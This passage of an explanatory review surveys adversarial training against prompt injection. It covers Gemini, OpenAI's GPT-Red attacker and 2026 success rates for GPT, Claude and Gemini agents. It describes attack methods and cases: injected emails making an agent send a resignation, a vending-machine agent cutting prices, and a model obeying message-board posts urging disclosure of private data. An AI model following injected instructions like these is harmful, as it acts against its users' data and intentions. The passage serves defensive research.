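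1. The researchers generated varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information.
2. The three methods found injections that worked, and a language model rewrote them into thousands of variants.
3. For each successful attack, the researchers produced a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept only responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.
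4. Gemini trained to give these responses, and also trained on attacks by reinforcement learning.

The training data included the email function but not the calendar one. Shi and colleagues then reran all three methods from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best injection each method found.

| Function | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
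| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell by about 47% on average, which matches the average fall in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. But an attacker who can choose the method will choose TAP, whose success rate on the calendar function fell by only 5 points. TAP also needed fewer queries there after the hardening, 2,160 instead of 4,320.

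Resistance to Beam Search transferred fully to the unfamiliar function, while resistance to TAP barely transferred. The new function can't fully explain the weak resistance to TAP, since Actor-Critic, which also produces readable text, lost more of its effectiveness on the calendar function than on email. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and the comparison includes no version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater capability made the readable attacks more effective. If so, the training may have helped more than the table shows.

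Shi and colleagues tested both Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the fine-tuning data. The injections' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The 18% isn't directly comparable with TAP's 94.6%, which comes from another function and from the best injection found rather than an average over many. Still, the researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini's robustness had they tested only these older attacks.

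However, adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always strengthen it. In separate tests of eight defences around Gemini 2.0, adapted attacks did at least as well as injections found on the undefended model in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences give the attacker a poor signal to learn from without removing the weakness, much as robust robot arms gave the imitation attack too little signal. Testers should therefore run the old attacks as well as the adapted ones.

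A warning in the prompt protected the calendar function against TAP better than adversarial training did. Telling the model not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning could also stop users from deliberately sharing such information, and Shi and colleagues think it may work less well against attacks that need several function calls.

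### When attackers adapt to published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The attacks propose texts, score them on the defended model and use the best to produce the next batch. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most defences had reported success rates near zero.

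Three of the defences train the model on examples of attacks. Only 2% of a fixed set of injections had succeeded against MetaSecAlign, but a search in which a language model kept modifying the most promising texts reached 96% in the same environment. Against StruQ, Nasr and colleagues used an attacker whose own weights were retrained through reinforcement learning, like those of the attackers that beat KataGo. It succeeded in every case they tried. The same type of attacker also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content.

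Nasr and colleagues blame the fixed or weak attacks in the training data, pointing out that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimised during training. Their results are therefore weaker evidence against training with an attacker that keeps learning. But they are a reason to doubt the low attack success rates for Gemini's warning, since the search attack got past two other prompt-based defences more than 95% of the time.

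Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. In a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest together broke every one.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop of attack and retraining for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the attacker, to write prompt injections. Before submitting an injection, the attacker can send drafts to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on each draft and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the injection. OpenAI then trains the browser agent against attacks that currently work, and repeats the process.

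This attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't. It also tries to trigger more than a single function call, and OpenAI reports attacks that steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an injected email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the training. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. The updated agent flagged the injection in a demonstration, but one case is almost no evidence of how well the training transfers.

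The later GPT-Red paper gives more detail about the rewards. In its simplest form, the attacker's reward for a prompt injection is

$$r_{\text{att}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the text obeys the rules and the victim carries out the attacker's goal,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. The attacker and the defender can both fail, for instance if the defender ignores the injection but also abandons the task. Unlike the robot arms in RAT-ATLA, this defender has an incentive to resist even an attack that leaves the user's task intact.

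Wallace and colleagues train the attacker and defender together. In a smaller experiment, they compared this with training a defender against a language model that was prompted to attack but not trained. The defender that faced a learning attacker became the most robust on held-out tests of direct injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. Later versions of the attacker did better against almost all versions of the defender, old and new, so there was little sign that it forgot old skills as it learned new ones.

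Attackers trained against a single defender tended to settle on one narrow type of attack, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. This reverses the setup in which one agent trains against a population of attackers, but both are meant to prevent a narrow solution.

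GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. It then attacked an agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

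OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from an earlier competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. The apparent conflict with the contest in which people beat the automated search may arise because that contest pooled the successes of hundreds of participants. GPT-Red could also test and revise its attacks on the victim. An untrained GPT-5.5 attacker did about as well as the humans when it couldn't query the victim, and much better when it could.

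### How far GPT-5.6's resistance extends

OpenAI used injections from the finished GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train several of GPT-5.6's predecessors. GPT-Red was no longer learning when it generated the injections for GPT-5.6, although it had been trained against many defenders.

For one test, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back several datasets and all of agentic coding, in which an agent edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set and 89% in the best case. This shows substantial transfer to stronger attacks and new settings, but the results are much weaker than the model's headline figures. In OpenAI's summary, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

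GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition. When GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attack text, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. However, GPT-Red had been trained against earlier models, and Wallace and colleagues do not report training an attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. KataGo's hardened networks also looked safe when they had been tested only against existing attackers.

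Neither company found that hardening made its models noticeably worse at ordinary work, whereas the safe robots lost about 30% of their reward. Google DeepMind's published evidence is mainly that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as well as other top models on a public leaderboard. This is a weak test of whether an agent now too often treats harmless page content as an attack. OpenAI also tested for unnecessary refusals and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

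### Success rates in 2026

The attack success rates developers published in 2026 are much lower than Gemini's in 2025, but the attacks and the definitions of success differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on GPT-Red's attacks and on a fixed benchmark of 1,810 attacks from competitions run by Gray Swan, a security firm. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Gray Swan results for two of Anthropic's Claude models, and VentureBeat reports tests of one of them against an adaptive attacker.

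| Victim | Attack | Fixed or adapted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | Adapted by queries | 3.77% per attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Adapted by queries | 0.21% per attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | Probably fixed | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
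| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Probably fixed | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Gray Swan's Shade tool | Adapted | 7.03% per attempt, 2.09% with safeguards |

The OpenAI and Anthropic results on the Gray Swan benchmark may not be comparable, because the companies may have used different versions of it or different safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra's two results suggest that its robustness is partly specific to the attacker OpenAI trains with. The fixed attacks succeeded at least once in 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, so their average success rate per attempt was at least 0.57% (8.5% divided by 15). That is almost three times GPT-Red's 0.21%, even though only GPT-Red could adapt to the model. The two tests use different scenarios, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. Even so, a tester who relied on GPT-Red alone would have overestimated Astra's robustness.

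Rates per attempt also understate what a persistent attacker can do. VentureBeat cites a test of an Anthropic agent that controls a computer screen, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 16 attempts would have been enough to reach 95%. The agent's vulnerability must therefore vary widely between scenarios, with attacks succeeding almost immediately in some and failing on every attempt in others.

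Results also depend on what the agent is doing. In coding, 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded, but VentureBeat puts the figure for its browser agent at 31% before safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet, that result is still consistent with a true rate as high as 2.3%. It also depends on the strength of the attacker. Anthropic tested an earlier browser extension with an adaptive attacker that tries and combines techniques known to work. Such an attacker may miss an entirely new technique. Willison (2026), commenting on a test in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed, accepts that training makes attacks much harder but still advises against deploying agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

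Google's models seem to have stayed more vulnerable than competitors' models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's summary of an Anthropic report, covers a comparison of 14 models. Attacks on the weakest Gemini model succeeded up to 75.6% of the time within 100 attempts, versus 4.8% for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. A Google competitor ran this comparison, and it doesn't show how much Gemini's adversarial training helped.

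Another test in the Astra system card shows that a model that resists most injections can still obey text from an untrusted source. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board, where posts urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, followed these instructions 52% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.
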